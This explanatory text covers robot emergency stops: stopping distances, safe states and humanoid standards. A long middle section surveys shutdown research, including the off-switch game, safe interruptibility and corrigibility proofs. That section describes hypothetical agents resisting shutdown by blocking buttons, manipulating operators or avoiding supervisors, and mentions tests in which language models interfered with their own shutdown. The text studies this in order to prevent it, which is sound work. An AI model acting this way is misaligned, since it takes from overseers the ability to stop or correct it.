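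A robot that depends on a remote AI model also needs a heartbeat from the model's computers, and its designers need to decide what happens when that heartbeat stops. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define "approved exit states" for when an autonomous robot loses its authorisation to act. A robot halfway through lowering a pallet may need to finish lowering it.

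Hold-to-run controls, which include the dead man's switch, apply the same principle to a person's hand. OSHA describes a three-position version for robot programmers who have to stand within reach of the arm. The robot moves only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened or electrocuted person may clench their hand. The arm must also stay below 250 millimetres per second, so if it takes half a second to stop, it moves at most 12.5 centimetres. These precautions are justified because many robot accidents happen during programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation, according to Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cites.

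### How much distance a stop needs

A stop protects a person only if the robot comes to rest before the two meet. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, sets out how far from a hazard a protective device must be for that to happen. The standard calls this the separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula:

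S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm. T is the time from when the sensor reacts until the danger has passed, made up of the safety circuits' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. D<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far a hand or foot can get past the device before the device reacts. Z covers other factors that could reduce the margin, such as measurement error or weakening brakes.

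Suppose a scanner guards a robot arm. The safety circuits take 0.15 seconds to respond, the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop and the tolerance is 0.05 seconds, so T is 0.5 seconds. Somebody walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the edge of the scanner's zone must be at least that far from the arm before any allowance is added. If the two allowances came to 35 centimetres, the distance would be 1.15 metres. Every extra tenth of a second adds another 16 centimetres, so a slow computer in the safety circuit increases the floor space needed around the arm.

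The distance grows when the robot itself is moving. The 2024 edition includes a further term for this, which Pilz calls S<sub>M</sub>:

S<sub>M</sub> = v<sub>0</sub> × T − (d/2) × t<sub>m</sub>² + (a/2) × t<sub>SRP/CS</sub>²

Here v<sub>0</sub> is the robot's starting speed, d is its deceleration, t<sub>m</sub> is its braking time, a is any acceleration that might occur before the brakes act, and t<sub>SRP/CS</sub> is the response time of the safety circuits. If the warehouse robot is already at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, has the same times as the arm, and slows by 5 metres per second every second, it travels 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.525 metres before it stops. Adding the 0.8 metres for a person walking towards it gives about 1.33 metres, again without allowances. Braking that hard might also topple the boxes, but gentler braking would need more room.

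These distances are for automatic devices. A person at a stop button first has to notice the danger, decide to act and press it, which could easily take a second and a half. The warehouse robot would travel more than two metres before the time counted in the formula even started.

ISO 13855 also has limits that matter outside the factory. It applies only to people aged 14 and over and does not cover approaches by running, jumping or falling. Robots in shops and homes will encounter young children who do all three. The standard also excludes risks from "gravity falls", which are the main danger with some robots.

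### The cost of false stops

A safety system that stops the robot at any sign of a possible hazard will often stop it when there is no danger. If each of a hundred warehouse robots halts once a day because of dust on a scanner and each restart takes three minutes, the operator loses five robot-hours a day. The lost time may be justified if it protects people, but it gives the operator a reason to widen the scanner's tolerances or have it taped over. Restarts are also risky. OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot hazards, because workers in a hurry to resume can miss a step or fail to see where a colleague is standing.

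Robots controlled by AI models make the trade-off harder, since a supervising program often has to predict whether the model is about to fail. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* (Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in a simulation. The robot was told in ordinary language to fetch an object from a drawer or sort a cluttered table, under poor lighting, with parts of the scene hidden or with unreliable sensors. A supervising program estimated the risk of failure and either let the model continue, paused it to take another look, or handed control to a conventional motion planner.

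Without supervision, the robot completed 57.5% of the tasks. With a supervisor whose risk estimates the researchers had adjusted to match real failure rates, it completed 77.2%, with an average of 11.5 interventions per attempt. A cruder supervisor that stepped in at a lower level of doubt had an even higher success rate and better collision results, but it intervened 21.6 times per attempt. Whether the extra interventions are worthwhile depends on how disruptive each one is, and people may not want to buy a robot that pauses twenty times to open a drawer.

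The simulated robot sometimes still hit things during a pause or while the conventional planner controlled it. Ghaleb and colleagues make no claim about physical robots, but their result is a reason not to assume that a paused robot is safe.

It makes sense to design a robot to err on the side of stopping only if the stop itself is harmless. For a robot arm behind a fence, many false stops are acceptable because each one only reduces production a little and endangers nobody. But a self-driving car that brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway may cause a crash.

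### When cutting the power does the harm

A robot's safe state depends on what gravity and momentum will do once its motors stop. The table lists robots roughly in order of how much of the robot must keep working for it to reach a safe state, from almost nothing to nearly everything.

| Robot | If it loses power at once | Safe state to design for | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Brakes clamp, perhaps off its path | Held still | Springs in the brakes |
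| Lifting robot | A weak gripper drops the load | Load held, or lowered onto a support | Grip, and sometimes its own power supply |
| Surgical robot | An instrument may sag, let go or stay clamped | Instruments held still until staff withdraw them | Brakes, a manual release and often backup power |
| Drone | It falls | Landed | Motors, battery and some navigation |
| Driverless car | It may stop in a traffic lane | Parked out of traffic | Steering, brakes and sensors |
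| Walking humanoid | It falls over | Kneeling, sitting or lying, then unpowered | Leg motors, balance sensors and control software |

Even a fixed arm can be dangerous when it stops or loses power. OSHA warns that a hydraulic arm can drop on a worker if a line bursts and the arm loses pressure. If a braked arm has pinned a worker, rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand and need to know beforehand whether the arm will sink when they do.

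When a lifting robot loses power, a gripper held shut by springs keeps its load, but one that uses suction or an electromagnet lets go. Prather and Keller cite guidance in an ISO technical report that designers should make sure a loss of power does not cause the robot to drop its load. Under ISO 13850, magnetic chucks or brakes may have to keep working after an emergency stop. Stopping safely is even harder for a robot that lifts people. If it is helping an old man out of bed when a nurse presses the button, it must neither drop him nor hold him half upright until a technician arrives. It should probably lower him slowly, which requires power, working sensors and some knowledge of where the bed is.

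Stopping a surgical robot can also be dangerous. An instrument that opens when the power fails may release a blood vessel it was holding closed, and one that stays shut may tear tissue if the patient moves. Holding still is usually the better default because it gives the staff time to decide what to do, if they can open the instrument by hand.

A drone cannot hover without power. If it lost power at 50 metres, it would hit the ground in a little over three seconds, at about 110 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. Many drones therefore respond to a lost heartbeat signal by hovering, returning to their takeoff point or landing on the spot, and some carry a parachute. Some also have a control that cuts the motors in flight. Using it makes sense if the drone is heading for a crowd or an airport and there is an empty field below.

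Engineers call a driverless car's safe state the minimal risk condition. The car comes to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish its trip. How safely it can stop depends on what has failed. If one camera has failed, the car may be able to drive to the next lay-by. If the steering has failed, it may only be able to brake in its lane with the hazard lights on. A stop button for passengers should therefore leave the power on and start the safest stop the car can manage.

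Moving to a safe state can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible response to most faults, but here staying put was safest, and the software did not detect that she was under the car.

### Humanoids and their unfinished standard

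Walking robots are the hardest to stop safely. A fixed arm is safe with its joints braked and its power off, but a humanoid in the same condition may be off balance and tip over. Prather and Keller's study group counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. The average model is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and nearly all have a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. If a robot of that height tips over with its joints locked, it falls roughly like a rigid pole, and its top hits the floor at almost 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. Prather and Keller say a falling robot could trap pets, toddlers or elderly people, among others.

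Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* concludes that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may be worse than the hazard that prompted it. Category 2 would keep the robot on its feet, but it is the only category not allowed as an emergency stop. The remaining option is category 1, in which the robot would kneel or sit down under control before the power went off. This works well as long as the robot can still balance, but if the fault is in the balance control, the robot will fall whichever category is used.

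A humanoid needs software, often sophisticated software, to stop safely, so its emergency stop loses some of the independence that made it trustworthy. Designers can still separate the AI model that chooses the robot's tasks from a simpler controller that makes it kneel, and have the button trigger the controller without going through the model. POSITRON's *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, a vendor's white paper, proposes a similar separation between a predictable safety loop and the AI control. This limits what can go wrong, but the kneeling controller is still much more complicated than a relay.

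A stop that depends on balance is also much harder to test. According to Prather and Keller, there are no test methods for measuring or validating safety functions of this kind, and failures per hour are a poor measure of them. Whether a humanoid kneels successfully depends on its posture, its load and the floor, so a success rate would be a better measure. At a 99% success rate, a fleet of a hundred humanoids that each make one emergency stop a day would have about one fall a day.

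Even a successful stop may involve movements that endanger someone. A robot about to topple may have to take a step or throw out an arm, and it could hit the person it was stopping for. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from creating new hazards, and a humanoid can't always comply. The person at the button may also have to consider which way the robot will fall before pressing it, which ISO 13850 is meant to prevent.

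Keeping people further away would help. POSITRON proposes adding the fall zone to the separation-distance formula. For a humanoid of average height that topples from where it stands, this would increase the distance from 0.8 metres in the earlier example to about 2.4 metres, and a robot already walking forwards would need more. This may be practical in a factory but is much less so in a kitchen, and keeping people away defeats the purpose of a robot meant to work with them. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, an expert named Wise makes a similar point, saying that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact with everything, while humanoids are useful because they touch things.

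No published ISO standard yet deals with these problems. A proposal for a new one, reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, describes the gaps in the existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving about, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in industry. An American standard for mobile robots allows for legged machines, but Prather and Keller found that it addresses only the danger of tipping over under a badly placed load.

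The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company taking part in the work. If that timetable holds, the standard will appear around the middle of 2028. European standards bodies started a parallel project in January 2026, according to the German body DIN. By the middle of 2026 the ISO text was a committee draft, which ISO's *Robotics* lists as under consultation. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that until the standard appears, companies that use two-legged robots bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls themselves.

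The draft covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out household robots and robots that a person steers continuously by remote control. A humanoid in a home would come under the standard for personal care robots, which calls for designers to minimise instability and, Prather and Keller note, refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. China is working on a separate ethics standard for humanoids. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, reports that the Chinese draft calls for a one-click switch to turn off the robot's emotional behaviour, which would do nothing about a robot that is falling over.

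A manufacturer can buy a stop button that has passed a standard hammer test, but there is no standard test to show whether a humanoid will kneel when somebody presses it. Research has not filled this gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety, with far fewer on standards, which lag behind the technology. Research on AI at work in general has similar gaps. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, the 2026 review that found almost no proposed controls tested in practice, kept 216 sources from 25,925 search results. Only 27 of them dealt with physical injury, and 11 of those were primary research, while 120 dealt with job losses and the labour market. These counts measure how much people have written about each danger, not how serious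 it is.

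## Would a learning machine allow itself to be switched off?

A machine that pursues a goal can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no wish to survive, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a slogan for this from its co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

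Suppose the warehouse robot scores one point for each box it delivers, and its software chooses the plan with the highest expected score. It has ten boxes left. If it carries on as normal, there is a 30% chance that somebody will switch it off halfway through, leaving five boxes undelivered, so its expected score is 8.5. If it first parks a pallet in front of the stop button on the wall, it has time to deliver only nine boxes, but nobody can switch it off, so its expected score is 9 and the software chooses this plan. It "prefers" the plan only in the sense that 9 is more than 8.5, which is how researchers in this field generally use words like "prefer" and "want".

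Most factory robots could not choose whether to be switched off, because nothing in their programs represents the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. This becomes difficult when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button, blocking access to it, talking its operators out of pressing it, or building another machine that has no button.

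Soares and colleagues consider the obvious remedy, deducting points for blocking the button, unsatisfactory because a penalty covers only the kinds of interference its designer thought of, and the system still gains by finding others. A two-point penalty would bring the pallet plan down to 7, but the robot may then score better by working in a corner of the warehouse that has no button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the premise. A machine may have many goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, staying on against those wishes may hinder its goals more than it advances them. The coffee argument shows that a machine with a single goal has a reason to resist. In a machine with several goals, the strength of that reason depends on what the goals are and how much each one counts.

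### How interruptions distort learning

Interruptions can also change how a robot does its ordinary work, even if nothing in its software represents the switch. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it goes out, it rains and somebody has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner set the rewards to favor the outdoor work.

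Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce another bias. They propose a standard called safe interruptibility, which requires the robot to learn to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

Whether a robot meets this standard can depend on one detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step they adjust the estimate:

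Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The two rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whatever the robot does next, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, even if an interruption forced it.

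Suppose the robot has stepped outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. If somebody then stops the robot, Q-learning still credits the step outside with the 1 (reduced by γ), while Sarsa credits it with 0. If somebody stops the robot half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around half of what it should be. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that a Q-learning agent behaves as if it will always act optimally in future, and so ignores the possibility that someone will change its behaviour.

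Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, a robot chooses between a route with a reward of 1 per step, where interruptions occur, and a route with a reward of 0.9 per step and no interruptions. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, the first route has a total value of 2 and the second 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first route's value drops to 1.75 or less, and Sarsa learns to take the second. A small change to the algorithm, called Safe-Sarsa, fixes this. When somebody interrupts the robot, Safe-Sarsa updates its table with an action the robot would have chosen for itself instead of the one forced on it.

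The proof requires that a press of the button sometimes has no effect during training, because to learn properly the robot has to keep trying everything, including actions that would always get it interrupted. The chance that a press works can rise towards certainty, but only slowly. Orseau and Armstrong show that one sufficient schedule is 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. This would be fine in a simulator, but an emergency stop on a real robot has to work every time. A designer who insists on that may lose the guarantee that the robot learns the best behaviour, but this seems an acceptable loss.

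A robot that ignores the possibility of interruption does not prepare for it, so it may carry a load in a way that is stable only while the motors have power. Orseau and Armstrong think a related problem, preparing for scheduled interruptions, may need a completely different solution. For example, if a robot is switched off at two every morning, its owner would like it to put down what it is holding at five to two.

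They also prove a version of their result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is evidence against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. However, they leave open whether designers can easily adapt policy-search methods, which adjust a robot's behaviour directly. Developers now train many walking robots this way.

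### A robot with a reason to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. Their robot knows about its off-switch and has a reason not to disable it, because it is trying to do what a person wants and isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the warehouse robot is about to throw out a stack of old boxes. Let U be what this is worth to its supervisor. If she wants the boxes gone, U is +10. If they contain records she needs, U is −20. The robot estimates an 80% chance that she wants them gone. It can throw them out without asking her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

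Acting at once is worth the average of U, written E[U]. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a supervisor who knows what she wants will let it proceed when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so the result is whichever is larger, U or 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, waiting can never be worse than the alternatives:

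Acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Switching off: 0

Deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The four extra points are the loss that the supervisor prevents. Her decision is valuable to the robot because it carries information about U, which a power cut does not. If the power failed half the time regardless of what was in the boxes, waiting would be worth only 2 points, and the robot would do better to act immediately.

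Supervisors make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, she lets a good disposal go ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e

With an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 6.8, still well above the 4 from acting. The two are equal when she is wrong one third of the time. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot serves her better by ignoring her.

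*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula in which the two kinds of mistake can have different rates. In the example, unnecessary stops lose more value than missed bad disposals. Deferring to a supervisor who catches every bad disposal but also stops half of the good ones is worth only 4. Deferring to one who approves everything is also worth 4, because the robot would have done the same by itself.

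Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, the supervisor might stop 27% of the good disposals and let through 12% of the more serious bad ones, and deferring would then be worth about 5.4. Experiments would be needed to find out how often people get such decisions wrong, because the model can't show this.

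### Where the case for deferring fails

The argument depends on the robot being unsure. A robot certain that U is +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from deferring, so even a slight chance of human error makes acting the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general: a robot that is certain of its values has no reason to defer unless the human never makes a mistake. This is worrying because neural networks are often overconfident. But a robot made as unsure as possible would ask about everything and get little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from.

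They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on its own. Showing the toddler "a big red off switch" would be irresponsible, they write, because the toddler could not tell a driving fault from ordinary driving. That is sensible for toddlers, but the robot in the model estimates how reliable the person is, so a robot that underestimates an adult's judgement would also disregard her. A law requiring a kill switch would presumably need the switch to work regardless of how reliable the robot estimates the person pressing it to be.

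A robot that is unsure what a person values can also be wrong about it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that learns what a person values but has a 10% chance of a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of those cases, the error leads the robot to pursue something that leaves the person 50 points worse off. This lowers the expected result by 2.5 points, and the person can never gain more than 2 when things go well, so on average the person is worse off with the robot than without it. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot interprets the command using the same faulty values and calculates that it should carry on.

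Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection. They imagine a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but left unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is unsure how to satisfy them, not whether their satisfaction is the right goal.

The robot may also know things that its supervisor doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can give even a well-meaning robot a reason to bypass a person who never makes mistakes. In their example, an AI assistant has some computer code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and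 running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. So the assistant that serves the user best gives her no chance to refuse in half of all cases.

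If the robot could explain everything it knows, the problem would be solved, because the person could then safely make every decision. Smaller improvements don't always help. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, made the robot defer less often. Warehouse robots will often know things their supervisors don't, since a robot with scanners on every side can see round a rack that blocks a supervisor's view.

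Garber and colleagues note that asking must also have no downside. If the supervisor's lost time counted for more than four points, the robot in the earlier example would throw out the boxes without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their robot's only source of information is the human's decision. With another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

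### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

If a machine resists shutdown because it would lose points, its designers could give it points to make up for the loss. Soares and colleagues examined this idea in the 2015 paper that gave "corrigibility" its technical meaning in AI, which is a system's tendency to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. They wanted a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job well.

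In their model, the machine scores for its work if nobody presses the button and receives a fixed payment for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. By spending some effort, which reduces the value of the work to 9, the machine can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If the payment is c, its options are worth:

Leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c

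Preventing a press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Causing a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The machine does best by preventing the press if the payment is below 7.75, and by causing one if it is above 10.25. Causing a press could be harmful, because a machine that cannot reach its own button might do something alarming so that its operators press it. The machine leaves the button alone only if the payment lies between those two values, and this range narrows as the machine loses less reward by interfering. If it loses none, the payment has to be exactly 10.

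The payment has to change with the value the machine expects from continuing to work. If a rush order raises that value to 15, a payment of 10 is too low, and the machine starts protecting itself from the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested making an AI indifferent in this way. In his example, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. Without indifference, the AI has a reason to seize the detonator or the person holding it.

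Soares and colleagues prove that a machine with a continuously adjusted reward shuts down when its button is pressed, and will not do its work any worse to change the chance of that happening. But until the button is pressed, the machine acts exactly as if it never will be. If it were writing the software for a building site's heavy equipment, for example, it would leave out the code that lets the equipment halt safely on command, because that code takes a little extra work and is useful only if someone presses the button.

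The machine may also arrange for its off button to be pressed whenever it gets bad news. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects to gain 5 on average. Suppose it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, so that the button stays unpressed only on heads. Because the machine values its plans by what happens when the button is not pressed, it now expects 10. Soares and colleagues did not find a reward rule that met all five of their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of rewriting a machine's goal that meets four of them, with an extension for the requirement about building other machines.

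Some researchers would give an AI the goal of being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, argue that an AI with this goal would switch itself off if it escaped its operators' control, so its escape would do little damage. They acknowledge the objection that the AI might manipulate people into switching it off, but consider this objection less serious than Soares and colleagues do. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses a similar design and adds the worry that the AI might launch several powerful AI systems before shutting down, to make sure it stays off.

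### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether an agent could shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they lose something by doing so.

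One of the theorems, as Thorstad sets it out, concerns an agent that can make a press of the button more likely, make it less likely, or leave the button alone. The agent has consistent preferences, favours better chances of better outcomes, plans ahead, and does not mind tampering with the button as such. It will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably cause one if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two, which will seldom be true of an agent that is good at pursuing goals.

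In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button. An impatient agent that gets a reward of 1 per step and halves the weight of each later step values its whole future at 2. A more patient agent that gives each step 99% of the weight of the one before values its future at 100, so it can justify giving up fifty times as much reward to protect it. Designers generally want patient robots, since an impatient one would neglect to charge its battery.

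Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the machine to stop. A dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but it drops it when its owner says so. An agent may also prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked, either because it cares about the request or because the request is evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad is mainly concerned with requests to prevent a catastrophe, which even an agent with a modest regard for people would have strong reason to take seriously. The reply is weaker for a warehouse, where somebody might press the button because a person is in danger or because the floor needs sweeping. Since 2025, researchers have reported tests in which some language models interfered with their own shutdown, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduced this in most of those models.

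Thornley proposes building an agent with incomplete preferences. It would prefer an hour of good work to an hour of bad work, and a day of good work to a day of bad work, but it would have no preference between working for an hour and working for a day. That would remain true even if the hour's work improved from good to excellent. The agent would therefore have nothing to gain by delaying its shutdown.

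Cullen, working with Thornley's ideas, and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way, according to Thorstad. The agents move around a small grid, collect coins and can press a button that lengthens the game. The training reduces the reward for game lengths an agent has already chosen often, so it learns to vary them. The researchers measure how evenly it does so with

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

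where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, this is highest, at 1, when the agent chooses each half the time. The trained agents came close to the maximum and also collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they had chosen.

Thorstad thinks this sacrifices too much. If the short game offers one coin and the long game a hundred, an ordinary agent chooses the long game, while a neutral agent still picks either game with equal probability and averages 50.5 coins. The researchers know that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. A care robot that had no preference between running for an hour and running for a day might leave recharging to chance.

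Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks a small set of safety values above the robot's task. The ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A robot built this way would compare plans by safety first and count boxes only to choose between equally safe plans, so no number of boxes could justify parking a pallet in front of the button. Nayebi proves that these values are enough for corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, in which the robot may have private information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that, unlike the original off-switch game, this framework does not require the robot to be unsure of what people want.

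Nayebi also penalises any opening move that permanently removes future options, because disabling a switch often does so. But robots that cut, glue or demolish things routinely remove options, so somebody would have to decide which ones matter. The proof also assumes the robot has the specified values, so an engineer would still have to show that a trained robot had them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas: uncertainty about what people want, gaps in the robot's preferences, and some values that outweigh any amount of others.

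### What a separate stop circuit changes

Nearly all of this theory assumes that the machine's software decides whether to obey the button. On a robot whose stop circuit is separate from its software, pressing the button cuts power to the motors whatever the software has calculated. In Carey's model, hard-coding the faulty robot to obey a shutdown command lets the person turn an average loss into an average gain of 0.9 points. Carey argues that depending on one small, verified module is safer than depending on every assumption about the robot's values being right. A safety relay can serve as a very small module of this kind.

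The improvement disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey's robot then takes another route, and the bet is a losing one again. A real robot cannot override a relay, but it can travel with its button facing the racks or favour aisles where nobody is close enough to press it. It can do this without planning to. Cutting the power reduces the robot's reward, as the rain did in Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse, so a robot that learns by a method like Sarsa may drift towards places where people seldom stop it. Many robots do not learn once they are in use, but the same bias can return when the manufacturer retrains the model on records from the whole fleet, including records of stops.

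The legal scholar Daniel Gervais proposes in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* that the switch's code should prevent the machine from detecting it. That would be hard with a learning robot, because if its motors stop whenever somebody presses a button on its body, its training data will contain that pattern even if nobody has told it about the button.

A wireless stop that relies on a heartbeat signal is harder to evade, because the robot halts when the signal is missing and so gains nothing by blocking it. For a stop button, the manufacturer could measure how often people nearby can reach it before and after the robot is trained. A drop would be a warning even if the button's circuit worked perfectly.

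Walking robots have less protection because a humanoid needs working software to kneel before its power goes off. If that software is also learning to finish tasks, it could, according to the theory, learn to resist the stop. Designers can avoid this by giving the kneeling controller no task or reward that it would lose by stopping.

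## Do people switch a robot off when they should?

Even a stop button that no robot can interfere with does nothing until somebody presses it. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the time this takes into three parts:

T = T<sub>p</sub> + T<sub>d</sub> + T<sub>m</sub>

The person at the button needs time to notice that the robot is moving dangerously (T<sub>p</sub>), decide whether to press (T<sub>d</sub>), and move a hand to the button (T<sub>m</sub>). Someone gets hurt if the total time, T, is longer than the robot takes to reach them, or if the person at the button mistakenly decides that nothing is wrong.

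### Noticing, deciding and pressing

People watching a robot can notice a fault very quickly. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* gives typical human reaction times of 0.25 seconds for sight, 0.17 for sound and 0.15 for touch. Helander and colleagues timed nine men who had to hit a stop button whenever a robot arm overshot its target. When the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second, they took about 0.4 seconds and it overshot by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second, they took only 0.25 seconds because the overshoot was easier to see, but the arm still went 11 centimetres too far.

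Few people at work would do as well. The men had practised and were watching for an overshoot, which came three times in every 20 to 30 movements, whereas a worker beside a reliable robot may go months without seeing a fault. Helander and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, but times varied so much that the experimenters allowed 1.42 seconds to cover slower reactions. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second, the usual limit when a programmer stands near it, would travel 36 centimetres in that time, and the programmer's face may be only 20 to 30 centimetres away.

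Deciding is harder than noticing, because most odd movements are harmless. Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory, which weighs the cost of stopping a safe robot against the cost of not stopping a dangerous one. In a simplified version, a person should press when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the movement is dangerous, M is the cost of missing a real danger and F is the cost of a false alarm. If an injury is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary stop, a worker should press whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1%. If the foreman shouts at anyone who stops the line, a false alarm may feel ten times as costly, and the same worker will wait until the chance is about 1%. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can lead to accidents in this way.

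Worry about spoiling something can also make people slow to stop a robot. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms while a colleague stood by each arm with a stop button. By mistake, one arm replayed a movement recorded on the other, which had different surroundings, while a dancer was leaning back on cushions beside it. For about ten seconds people exchanged glances and shifted position, and the software operator made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody spoke. Then the arm swung towards the dancer's legs. The woman at the button pressed it about two seconds later, when the arm was close to the dancer's thigh.

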